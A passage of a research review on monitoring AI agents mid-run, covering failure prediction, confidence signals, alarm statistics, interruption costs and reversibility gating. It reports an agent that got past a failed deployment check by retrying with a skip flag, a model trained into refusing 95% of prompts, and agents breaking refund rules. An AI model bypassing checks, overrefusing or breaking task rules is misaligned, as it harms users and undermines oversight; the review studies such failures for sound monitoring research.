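A model can also appear to have learned to recover when it has only learned to refuse. The Qwen3Guard developers trained Qwen3-4B with a reward for safe output alone, and with reasoning on, its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 95%. When the reward also favoured helpful answers and penalised refusals, the refusal rate was 6%. The share of responses rated safe still rose, from 59% to 97% according to one independent judge and from 44% to 83% according to another. RECAP reportedly reduced unnecessary refusals too, but the training methods that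 Ri and colleagues tested mostly made models refuse more, without adding deliberation that affected the answer.

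## Predicting failure while an agent is still working

An agent's environment often reveals its mistakes, and the agent may then correct them before anyone intervenes. To measure how often this happens, Duan and colleagues collected 1,259 runs in which agents browsed websites, edited documents and spreadsheets, or moved between desktop applications. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) without help.

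The median recovery took two steps on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of browser and desktop work, and three on a separate set of web tasks, but the slowest took 78. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent never visibly recognised the error, so a monitor that waited for the agent to acknowledge its error would miss almost a quarter of recoveries. For example, the agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for no reason, then choose the product that met the requirements.

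| Model | Runs | Errors | Share corrected | Uncorrected errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 46% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 66% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 61% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 (web tasks only) | 273 | 201 | 33% | 0.49 |

Newer models can have longer time horizons because they make fewer errors or because they correct more of them. The newer of the two Claude models made about half as many errors per run as the older one and left 34% of them uncorrected, down from 54%. Together, these changes removed two-thirds of the lasting errors. Correction rates differed by a similar amount (44% against 64%) on tasks where all three OSWorld models made errors, so easier tasks do not explain the improvement. GPT-5 used a different agent program on different tasks, so its figures are not comparable with the others. Models newer than these four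 may recover more often.

Agents can fail a task even after correcting every error. Among runs with at least one marked error, agents completed the task in 60% of those where they corrected every error, 18% where they corrected some and 21% where they corrected none. An uncorrected error is therefore only a rough sign that V, the run's chance of success, is low.

Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from recovering. After correcting one error, an agent corrected 76% of later errors of the same type and 48% of later errors of other types. But correcting the first error already showed that the agent could correct that type, so the rate for the same type would be higher even if the agent had learned nothing.

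### Predicting whether an error will last

If about half of all errors disappear, a monitor needs to distinguish those from the errors that persist. Duan and colleagues built a predictor of whether an agent will recover from an error, using the task and up to five recent steps, ending at the error. It combines classifiers trained on earlier errors with a language model's assessment of the current one. Its accuracy was 74% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 77% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. Always predicting recovery would have been correct about 56%, 63% and 67% of the time, respectively.

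For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these results mean that the predictor caught about 40 of the 53 lasting errors in the test and wrongly flagged about 18 of the 67 errors that the agent later corrected. For the other two models, it wrongly flagged fewer of the corrected errors, about one in six or seven, but missed more of the lasting ones.

The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers told the predictor where each error was. A live monitor would first have to find the error, and language models that look for mistakes often report them in successful runs too. Duan and colleagues did not try any interruptions, so their results do not show whether acting on the predictions would help.

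### Confidence during a long search

A monitor could track the agent's own uncertainty instead of waiting for a definite error. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. The models answered difficult research questions using web search and a page reader, with up to 80 tool calls. At every step they stated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers also recorded signals from token probabilities, such as entropy.

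Confidence at the last step separated failed from successful runs with an average AUROC of 0.85. No signal exceeded 0.60 halfway through a run, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. Combining five signals in one classifier did not help. A rule that predicted failure whenever confidence at the halfway point was below 80 was right 68% of the time, while predicting failure for every run would have been right 62% of the time.

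Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search and tries another. In one successful run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 as it searched for one clue and then another. The search it ran when confidence was at 55 combined the clues and led to the correct answer, Francis L. Bartels, and confidence then rose to 95. A monitor that interrupted when confidence was lowest would have stopped the search that found the answer.

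Agents used phrases such as "let me try a different approach" in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and switched approaches an average of 8.5 times per run. Before the last switch, confidence barely correlated with whether the final answer was right (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because steps after the last switch are also closer to the end, when an agent has more evidence. A live monitor also cannot identify the last switch when it happens.

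The wording of the confidence question may contribute. In the main experiment, the models rated how likely the current step was to find useful information. Two other versions, tested on only one model, asked how likely the current path was to lead to the right answer, and the pattern was the same. None of the questions asked for V, which includes the chance that the agent will drop its current path and find a better one.

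Early signals can also be weak because the outcome is still open. Suppose that halfway through, half of the runs have V = 0.7 and the other half V = 0.3. Even a monitor given the exact V of each run would reach an AUROC of only 0.70. If every run had V = 0.5, the monitor would do no better than chance. Li and colleagues' runs did contain some information about the outcome by the halfway point, though. When a second model, GLM-5.1, checked GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for patterns such as repeated failed searches, it reached an AUROC of 0.68 at that point, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's stated confidence.

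Confidence was more informative on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Its AUROC halfway through a run was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Agents also switched paths less often there, about twice per run. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands, unlike searches, create and change files, so an early action limits what the agent can do later.

Another explanation is that the models recognised hard tasks. For Qwen3.5-122B, AUROC was already 0.76 a fifth of the way through and rose only to 0.78 by halfway. AUROC would probably have risen more if confidence were tracking the accumulating effects of earlier commands.

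### Whether repeated runs behave alike

Confidence would be more useful if a monitor could tell when an agent had settled on its final path. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for a sign of this in activations. They had Llama 3.1 70B answer 100 questions ten times each by searching for and reading documents, then compared its activations at the fourth step across runs of the same question. On questions where the activations were more alike, the runs tended to vary less in length, with a correlation of −0.35. The same relationship appeared in two other models and in Llama on a second set of questions.

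Much of the relationship arises because runs that have retrieved the same documents have similar text in their context, which leads to similar activations and similar next steps. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted the variation in length better than activations did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once the researchers controlled for that overlap, the activations added nothing detectable. On hard questions, there was no relationship, with a correlation of −0.02.

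Similar activations also did not indicate a correct answer. Average similarity was 0.90 on questions that the model usually answered correctly and 0.93 on questions where it usually gave the same wrong answer. A prompt to commit to one strategy made the runs more alike than a neutral prompt of the same length did, but it did not make them more accurate.

The measure may still help someone decide which questions should get more computation. With only three partial runs per question, a classifier distinguished the most stable fifth of questions from the least stable fifth with an AUROC of 0.81. But it has to compare several runs, so it cannot identify a point of no return within a single run.

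In this experiment, the question largely determined the outcome. The agent was right in all ten runs on 64 questions and wrong in all ten on 23. For those 87 questions, someone who knew the agent's record on a question could predict the result without looking at the run.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A detector can exploit this. Suppose an agent tries to fix two bugs in Django, a web framework, ten times each. It succeeds nine times on the first and once on the second. A detector that uses no data from the runs scores each attempt by its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second. AUROC compares each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones and counts a tie as half.

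| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Correct |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong |
| Same task | Same task | 9 + 9 = 18 | Tie |

The overall AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, which is high only because the detector's scores separate the harder task from the easier one. Within either task, every attempt has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.50 and the scores can't be used to predict which attempt will fail.

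The example comes from Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, who separate the two abilities with a formula:

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across tasks)

Here w is the share of pairs in which the same model attempted the same task. It is 18% in the example but at most about 0.07% in the large collections of runs studied, because most pairs come from different tasks. At that share, a detector that improved from guessing to perfect within tasks would gain less than 0.0004 in pooled AUROC if its comparisons across tasks stayed the same. Pooled AUROC therefore barely measures performance within a task, which is what someone needs to know when deciding whether to interrupt.

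A task's difficulty for a given model is V(0), the model's chance of success before the run begins. A monitor for points of no return has to detect how much V has changed since then.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested predictors on several datasets of agents' repeated attempts at the same tasks. The largest contained 80,036 runs in which three Llama 3 models used SWE-agent, a program that lets models fix software. A model's failure rate on its other attempts at a task predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.945 when runs from all tasks were pooled, but 0.50 when runs were compared within the same task. A predictor that read the first five turns of a run scored 0.69 pooled and 0.54 within tasks.

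On 67,074 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, a similar predictor scored between 0.49 and 0.50 when comparing runs of the same task, at every point from two to twenty turns. Its score was about 0.66 when runs from different tasks were pooled. EarlyEval, a published tool for predicting failure early, scored as high as 0.72 on the same runs before the agent had done anything, so that score can only reflect the task.

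Probes on the activations of two open-weight models did no better, averaging 0.51 within tasks during the first ten turns. For one of the models, the data ruled out a score above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal. The same activations identified the software project almost perfectly, which could easily produce a high score when tasks are pooled.

Among SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, prediction improved as the run went on, with the score within tasks rising from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Failures were also easier to predict for weaker agents. Across 17 models in another collection, the score was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The figures for individual models are noisy because that collection had only about 60 usable pairs per model, but a monitor that works on a weak agent may well stop working when someone upgrades the agent.

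These results do not rule out that early failures leave a trace. In the coding runs that Shen and colleagues resampled, V usually fell while the agent was only reading files. After five turns, V may not yet have fallen in most runs. Where it has, a wrong step during reading may look much like a right one.

Checking a run at a fixed fraction of its length can also inflate a score, because the checkpoint depends on the run's final length, which a live monitor does not know. One published method had an AUROC of 0.63 a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns, when a similar amount of the run was visible. Final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

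Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs from one collection under fixed token budgets. Stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only if the monitor's score within tasks was at least 0.84 to 0.93, but the early monitors they tested scored about 0.50 to 0.55.

### High scores from other monitors

Li and colleagues' figures also come from pooled tasks, so part of the 0.85 for final confidence may reflect differences in task difficulty. Difficulty probably doesn't explain all of it, because when they sorted GLM-4.7's BrowseComp tasks into three levels of difficulty, the AUROC five steps after the last path switch was still between 0.74 and 0.82 at each level. The 0.60 halfway through may also overstate what confidence reveals about a particular run.

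*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents whose activations and token probabilities are hidden. The monitor counts symptoms such as repeated actions, loops and error messages. At each step, it also asks the agent ten times what it intends to do and measures how much the answers differ. In one run, an agent that had to set a due date in January 2030 clicked "Previous Month" twice. The risk estimated from the symptom counts peaked at the second click. Two steps later, the agent's ten answers named seven different places to click.

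Across five models and two benchmarks, the full monitor's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.85. With thresholds that cut short at most 20% of successful runs, the best version caught about 44% of failing runs on each benchmark. The researchers apparently had only one run per model and task, so they could not compare a failed and a successful attempt by the same model. They also computed AUROC over prefixes instead of whole runs, and labelled a failed run's prefixes as failing from the first uncorrected error onward, so any signal that grows with time raises a monitor's AUROC. Pan and colleagues point out that the agent might still have recovered after that error.

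They also found that training on these labels instead of the final outcome reduced false stops from about 90% of successful runs to 28%. But they used the same risk threshold, 0.5, for both. The new labels mark fewer prefixes as failing, which lowers the predicted risks overall, so false stops would have fallen even if the monitor had become no better at telling failing runs from successful ones.

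PrefixGuard is a small neural network that reads a record of each step and estimates the chance that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) set its alarm threshold to flag about 10% of successful runs. At that setting, it caught 56% to 93% of failing runs on average, depending on the benchmark, and raised alarms earlier than the older methods they tested.

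Huang and colleagues have not measured how well it works on unseen tasks or agents. If the same tasks appear in training and testing, a network that reads the words in each step can learn which tasks agents usually fail. Task difficulty could account for much of the measured performance. On τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark that PrefixGuard also used, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure using only the failure rate of other attempts at the same task, and got pooled AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.90.

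Duan and colleagues retrained PrefixGuard to predict whether an error would last, and tested it on new tasks. Its accuracy was 59% to 60%, no better overall than always predicting recovery. This is weak evidence against PrefixGuard's original results, because the retrained version predicted something different and had only 559 errors to learn from.

The labels can also count runs that break rules as successes. Huang and colleagues checked 265 retail runs that τ²-Bench counted as successes and found that 21 broke at least one of five rules, such as the one on where a refund may go. A monitor trained on those labels would learn to treat such runs as acceptable.

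*The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*, by Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin, scores how abstract or detailed each piece of an agent's reasoning is and classifies the shape of the resulting curve. Their classifier predicted SWE-agent failures with an AUROC of 0.89. Task difficulty alone reached an AUROC of 0.945 on the SWE-agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, although the two sets of runs may differ.

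A second test is more convincing. On olympiad-level science problems, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin used the classifier to screen out weak attempts among five by DeepSeek-V3.2, which raised accuracy from 58% to 68%. The classifier was probably comparing attempts at the same problem, in which case difficulty cannot explain the gain. But the method gave negative results on a set of multiple-choice science questions and on reasoning by Qwen3-30B. The test also does not require an early warning, because the classifier chooses among finished attempts.

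*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to controlling for difficulty. To make some of its failed runs, the researchers inserted an error into a successful run by a team of agents and let the agents continue, so both versions had the same task. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to check a run after each step and either let it continue or identify the decisive error. The model raised false alarms on 2.4% of successful runs and identified the exact step of the error in 59.5% of failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the step almost as often, in 54.0%, but raised false alarms on 43.2% of successful runs.

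The low false-alarm rate depends on which runs the researchers kept. They removed successful runs with an invalid tool call or a step that strayed from the goal, and discarded inserted errors that the agents recovered from. The successful runs in the test were therefore nearly flawless, and the failed runs contained only errors that the agents did not recover from. A second benchmark contained only failed runs, so the researchers could not use it to measure false alarms.

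Duan and colleagues tried the same auditing procedure with a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on errors that might or might not last. It caught 34% of the lasting errors by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 43% of those by Sonnet 4.5 and 11% of those by Kimi K2.5. The trained auditor might do better, but Zhang and colleagues filtered out most of the cases needed to test whether it can tell a lasting error from one the agents will correct.

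## When interrupting does more good than harm

An interruption can rescue a run that was going to fail, but it can also ruin one that was going to succeed. Vasudev and colleagues use three rates to work out whether it helps overall:

- The failure rate, p, is the share of runs that fail without interruptions.
- The rescue rate, r, is the share of those failing runs that interruptions turn into successes.
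- The disruption rate, d, is the share of otherwise succeeding runs that interruptions turn into failures.

Rescues add p × r to the success rate and disruptions subtract (1 − p) × d. Interruptions therefore help only if p × r is larger than (1 − p) × d, which rearranges to

p > d / (r + d)

A more accurate monitor can improve both r and d, but they also depend on how the agent reacts to an interruption.

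In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household robot tasks, an agent built on Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time. Interruptions rescued 12% of its failing runs and disrupted 56% of its succeeding ones. At those rates, interrupting should help when the agent fails more than 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, of the time, as it did here. In 100 runs, interruptions would rescue about 10.7 of the 89 failures and ruin about 6.2 of the 11 successes, raising the success rate by about 4.5 points. If the agent had failed only half the time, interruptions with the same two rates would have lowered its success rate by 22 points.

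The pilot predicted the direction of the effect better than its size. The failure rate on all 202 tasks was 94%. The pilot's rates imply a gain of 8 points at that failure rate, but the best method gained 2.8. So few pilot runs succeeded that the disruption rate is very uncertain. Both rates probably also include some changes due to chance. An agent that solves a task half the time may fail on a second attempt without any interruption, and a comparison of the two runs would count that as a disruption. Chance rescues and disruptions cancel out in the overall change, but they make r and d unreliable for predicting the effect at a different failure rate.

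### An accurate critic that did harm

The critic with an AUROC of 0.94 caused the 26-point drop on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. An agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% of the questions correctly by itself, and 38% when the critic's alarms triggered one-step rollbacks. So the interruptions must have ruined at least 26 of every 64 runs that would have succeeded, or 41%.

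In every HotPotQA run that failed because of interruptions, the agent would otherwise have answered correctly within its first two steps. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. An agent built on Qwen3-8B had the answer immediately, but the critic interrupted it. The agent then began a search, which triggered another alarm, and ran out of steps without answering. Interruptions raised the share of MiniMax-M2.1 runs that ended with no answer from 3% to 46%.

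Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than the agent's ability to absorb a correction. Their results could also mean that the critic was less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. That figure pools steps from only 21 test tasks, so the critic could have scored well by recognising the hard ones. With Qwen3-8B on HotPotQA, interrupting on the critic's alarms gave a success rate of 51%, compared with 49% for interrupting equally often at random and 57% for not interrupting.

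Even a perfect predictor would have gained little from these rollbacks. If a monitor interrupts only runs that would fail, d is zero and the gain is p × r. The paper reports this gain as 4 to 8 points in its introduction and 3 to 8 in a later section. On HotPotQA, it would have been 7.7 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Running each task twice and always choosing the better run would have gained 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points, respectively. A perfect judge of finished runs doesn't exist either, but a judge can at least use the whole run.

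A better repair than a one-step rollback can raise the maximum benefit of interrupting. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) returned flagged runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let the agent continue from there. This rescued 45% of failures, compared with 16% for plain resampling, and raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. The gain is almost exactly p × r, the failure rate times the share of failures rescued (0.48 × 0.45, or about 22 points), so the repair must have disrupted few runs that would have succeeded. This is probably because Dubey could check results exactly, for example by recomputing a total from the figures that the agent's tools had returned. These checks flagged none of 63 successful runs. Most tasks do not allow such exact checks.

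### Acting now or waiting

After an alarm, a monitor can interrupt at once or give the agent time to correct itself. Suppose that at each step the agent corrects an open error with probability s, and that the error causes lasting harm with probability h. As with fatal errors over a long task, one or the other eventually happens if the run continues, and the chance that harm comes first is

h / (h + s)

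When s is 0.25, harm comes first in about 4% of cases (0.01 / 0.26) if h is 0.01, and in about 44% (0.2 / 0.45) if h is 0.2.

The decision also depends on costs. If lasting harm costs ten times as much as an interruption, and an interruption always prevents it, then interrupting at once pays when the chance of harm exceeds 10%. The monitor should wait in the first case and act in the second. (Some actions could do so much damage that a person should approve them beforehand.)

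With constant rates, an open error is equally likely to end in harm however long it has been open, so a monitor that was right to wait at the start should keep waiting. Real errors vary more. Suppose the agent corrects half of all errors quickly, with s = 0.5, and never corrects the other half. The table shows what happens to 100 errors if the monitor waits three steps and then interrupts any run whose error is still open.

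| Chance of harm per step | Corrected without help | Harmed while waiting | Interrupted after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43 | 2 | 54 |
| 20% | 35 | 38 | 27 |

At 1%, waiting avoids 43 unnecessary interruptions and allows harm in only two cases. It also raises the share of interruptions that stop an error the agent would never have corrected to about nine in ten. At 20%, waiting allows harm in 38 cases, which is hard to justify unless interruptions are very disruptive.

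The assumed speed of correction is realistic for some agents. In the web and desktop runs that Duan and colleagues labelled, agents corrected about half of all errors, usually within two or three steps. The value of h depends more on the task. Waiting usually does less harm during research than during coding, where Li and colleagues suggest that early commands limit what the agent can do later.

### False alarms over a whole run

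A monitor that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. If it raises a false alarm at 1% of steps, and these alarms are independent, it interrupts about 63% of good runs that last 100 steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| False alarms per step | Good runs of 10 steps interrupted | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 22% |

An interrupted run may still succeed. If one interruption in four ruins a good run, the 63% in the table means that about 16% of good runs are ruined. Real false alarms also tend to cluster, because a monitor's score changes little from one step to the next, so fewer runs receive one than the table suggests. The rate per run is therefore hard to estimate from the rate per step and is better measured directly.

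Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, define the false-alarm rate as the chance that a successful run of any length ever triggers an alarm. An alarm occurs if the highest score in the run exceeds the threshold. They therefore record the highest score in each of a set of successful runs and choose a threshold that few of those values exceed, with a margin for the limited size of the set. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of successful runs will trigger an alarm, they need at least 59 successful runs, or 299 for a limit of 1%.

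Their method can also accumulate evidence over several steps. Suppose tool calls return errors independently at 20% of steps in successful runs and 40% in failing ones. An error is then twice as likely in a failing run as in a successful one, and a step without an error is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, times as likely. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, and multiplies it by 2 after each error and by 0.75 after each step without one. In a successful run the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the score is a martingale like V. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so an alarm at 20 interrupts no more than 5% of successful runs, however long they are.

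That guarantee delays the alarm. In a failing run, the product grows by about 11% per step, so it typically takes about 29 steps to reach 20. If the run goes well for 30 steps before the error rate rises, the product will have fallen to around 0.06, and the alarm will take about 55 more steps.

Quickest change detection addresses this problem. It assumes that observations follow one pattern until an unknown moment and another afterwards, and aims to detect the change quickly while limiting false alarms. The best-known rule is CUSUM (cumulative sum). In the example above, CUSUM would use the same multipliers but never let the product fall below 1, so 30 good steps would not delay the alarm. *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025), which applies the rule in physics, reports Lorden's proof that, for independent observations, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case average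 delay for a given average time to a false alarm. Setting that average time is different from limiting false alarms per run, because a good run that continues long enough will eventually trigger an alarm. Long runs therefore need a higher threshold.

A score that triggers alarms must also be able to fall. Modgil replayed five coding runs through a program that modelled an agent's "frustration" as a score and raised an alarm when the score passed 0.7. In every run, the score passed that level between actions 12 and 21 and stayed above it until the end. According to an erratum, none of the program's rules could lower the score, so the alarms were not evidence that the agents were stuck.

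CUSUM can detect changes in text quickly. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats the first token of a false passage as the moment of change. At the same level of false alarms, a version of CUSUM with a statistic learned from data took 11 to 13 tokens to react, compared with 31 for a linear probe that scored each token separately. These figures cover only the passages that each detector caught. The paper calculates a theoretical minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens at a 1% false-alarm rate, so faster detection may be possible.

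The standard theory assumes that a change lasts, but agents correct many of their errors, so a rule that detects the start of an error as fast as possible will often interrupt a run that was about to recover. To detect a point of no return instead, researchers would have to train the rule on both runs that recovered and runs that didn't.

A whole-run guarantee also holds only if future runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Dubey calibrated a CUSUM monitor on an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B and applied it unchanged to one built on Llama 3.1 8B, with matched tasks and tools. The monitor flagged 75% of the healthy runs and had an AUROC of 0.53, which rose to 0.89 after recalibration on the new agent's runs. A new model may therefore need a new threshold even if nothing else changes.

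### Halting runs that are probably lost

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the run. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, developed a method for deciding when to stop and tested it on a coding agent built on Ministral 3 8B. A search program learned a set of readable rules from 180 past runs, based on events such as tool errors and repeated failed actions. At each step of a new run, the monitor checks whether any rule matches and updates a running total, much as a gambler's money changes after each bet, and it halts the run if the total reaches 100.

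With the paper's settings, a match multiplies the total by about 1.07 and a step without a match multiplies it by about 0.77. The total starts at 1, so even a run that matches at every step continues for 73 steps before the monitor can halt it. One step without a match cancels about four matches, so successful runs can contain many bad steps without triggering an alarm.

On 120 new tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the monitor halted 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, saving 34% of the tokens. Among the runs it let finish, the success rate was 21.6%, compared with 18.3% for all runs without the monitor. But the agent fixed fewer bugs, 19 instead of 22, because of the three successful runs that were halted. Halting a failing run does not rescue it, so r is zero and the condition p > d / (r + d) can never hold.

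Halting a run helps only if the saved computation has another use. With the monitor, the agent could use the same number of tokens to attempt about 183 similar tasks and solve about 29, instead of attempting 120 and solving 22. Someone with only 120 bugs to fix would have to use the saved tokens for second attempts, which would probably succeed less often because the halted runs were mostly on hard tasks.

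The method raised false alarms on 3 of the 22 successful test runs, or 13.6%. Its alarm threshold of 100 suggests a limit of 1%, but it also tolerated rules that matched too often on up to 10% of the successful training runs. That raises the limit to about 11%, before any allowance for differences between the training runs and new ones. With only 22 successful runs, 13.6% is consistent with a true rate well below or above that limit.

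### Warnings, rollbacks, reflection and restarts

An interruption can raise the success rate only if it changes what the agent does next. Vasudev and colleagues compared a generic warning with a one-step rollback. The table gives success rates for the versions that used the critic's raw scores.

| Tasks and model | No interruption | Rollback | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen3-8B | 57% | 53% | 51% |
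| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70% | 70% | 67% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 38% | 35% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 15% | 16% | 15% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16% | 17% | 15% |

Whether interrupting helped depended more on the failure rate without interruptions than on the choice between the two methods. More detailed warnings did not reliably work better. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation of what might be wrong, success on HotPotQA rose from 50% to 54% for Qwen3-8B, still below the level without interruptions. For MiniMax-M2.1, success fell from 37% to 25%.

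A program can also ask an agent to reflect during a run, or wait for the run to finish and restart it if the result looks doubtful. Li and colleagues compared these approaches on research questions with two models. In the reflection method, the agent stopped to reconsider and replan whenever its stated confidence fell below 80%. In the restart method, the agent completed the run. If its final confidence was below 90%, it began again with a message that its previous answer was probably wrong, up to a limit of ten attempts. For a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate for both models on all three sets of questions.

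The decision to restart was based on better information than the decision to reflect. At the halfway point, confidence below 90% flagged 96% of failing runs, but only 64% of flagged runs went on to fail, barely above the 62% failure rate for all runs. At the end, the same threshold flagged 76% of failing runs, and 88% of flagged runs had failed. A restart also gives the agent a clean context and another chance to find the answer by luck. The experiment doesn't separate these advantages, so it doesn't show whether reflection would still be worse if both methods used equally accurate signals. It also covers only tasks that an agent can safely repeat.

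Interruptions during a run can work when they respond to a specific fault. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu et al., 2026) presents a program that looks for invalid actions, loops and reasoning that doesn't match the evidence. For an invalid action, it prompts the agent for a corrected one. For the other faults, it describes the problem and adds up to five lessons from earlier successful recoveries, which it keeps out of the agent's context until they are relevant.

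The most direct test of these descriptions and lessons used 200 points that the program had flagged for intervention. From each point, one copy of the agent received the guidance and another continued without it. Within about ten steps, 60.5% of the guided copies had recovered from the fault, compared with 33.5% of the others. The guided copy had the better final score in 74 pairs and the worse one in 25, with 101 ties. Because both copies shared the same prefix, this design measures how much interrupting at that point changes the expected result. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since two unguided copies would also differ, but chance can't explain a gap as large as 74 to 25.

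With Qwen3.5-9B as the agent, Sentry outperformed four other intervention methods on all four benchmarks. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it raised the average score from 0.17 to 0.47, while the best of the other methods reached 0.26. When Ji and colleagues removed the check on whether the agent needed help, the score fell to 0.14, which was worse than with no assistance. Much of the overall gain came from repairing invalid actions, which is easier than correcting a bad plan. Only 34% of the looping or stalled coding runs recovered.

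These results are consistent with the case for restarts. Sentry's alarms depended on visible faults rather than stated confidence, and the agent alone scored so low that interruptions had few good runs to spoil. Ji and colleagues did not compare Sentry with restarting after a run was complete. Sentry used 54% more tokens than the agent alone, which would have been enough for some second attempts. For errors in written reasoning, a program can also cut the text back to the step before the first error, but only if it can locate that error.

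### Interrupting unfinished reasoning

All these methods assume that a model can use an interruption properly. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this on mathematics and programming problems, mainly with Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. They stopped each model 10% to 90% of the way through its reasoning, then demanded an answer, asked it to hurry or gave it new information.

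When the models had to stop and answer at once, they generally gave more correct answers the later they were stopped, so their partial reasoning was usually useful. But stopping them early did not always save time, because on harder problems they often continued reasoning in the answer itself, which could become ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, some of this reasoning appeared in code comments.

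Asking a model to hurry was riskier on hard problems. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B sometimes abandoned their reasoning within a few tokens and gave a wrong answer, a failure Wu and colleagues call panic. Accuracy fell by up to 30%. On easy problems the same request did little harm.

New information caused the largest losses, up to 60% when it came late. One programming problem originally allowed scores from 0 to y, and an update changed the minimum to 1. The model detected the conflict but treated the update as possibly wrong. Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors after updates to this kind of doubt, although GPT-OSS-20B showed little of it. Agents have similar trouble. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, updates from simulated users generally improved success, but the gains were uneven.

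Much of the problem depended on wording. Wu and colleagues added a sentence in the model's own voice stating that the update came from the user and that the model had verified this. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems. It helped less on competition mathematics and programming, and Qwen3-8B remained fragile in programming. In most cases, the model still used fewer tokens in total than if it had started again.

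A monitor could use the same wording to make a model accept its warnings, but its warnings are sometimes wrong. Every update in these tests was correct and necessary, so the results show how to raise the rescue rate but do not measure the disruption rate. A model that accepts every correction would also accept a false alarm and might abandon a sound solution.

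## Irreversible actions and the limits of human reaction time

An agent can do permanent damage even in a run that is going well, and a run that is unlikely to correct itself may do no lasting harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried it with a flag that skipped the check. If success means deploying the software, the retry may even have raised V, the run's chance of success, although a fault in the new version could have disrupted systems that other people used.

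Preventing permanent damage doesn't require knowing whether the model has committed to a bad course. A program can hold each action before it takes effect, determine what it would change and check whether that change could be reversed. Predicting that a run will fail would not identify the dangerous command, even in command-line tasks, where an agent's confidence predicts failure earlier.

### Sorting actions by reversibility

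Auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, sorts actions roughly by the harm they could do:

- Actions that change nothing, such as reading files or searching text, run at once.
- Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
- Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, goes to a classifier first.

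Auto mode also suspends broad permissions that the user granted earlier, such as permission to run any Python script. Otherwise, the commands that can do the most damage would bypass the classifier.

An action's type is only a rough guide to whether it can be undone. Version control restores only committed versions, so an agent that overwrites uncommitted work may destroy it permanently. A web request that seems only to read a page can send a password to a stranger's server in the URL. A delete command that is harmless in a temporary folder can be disastrous in shared storage.

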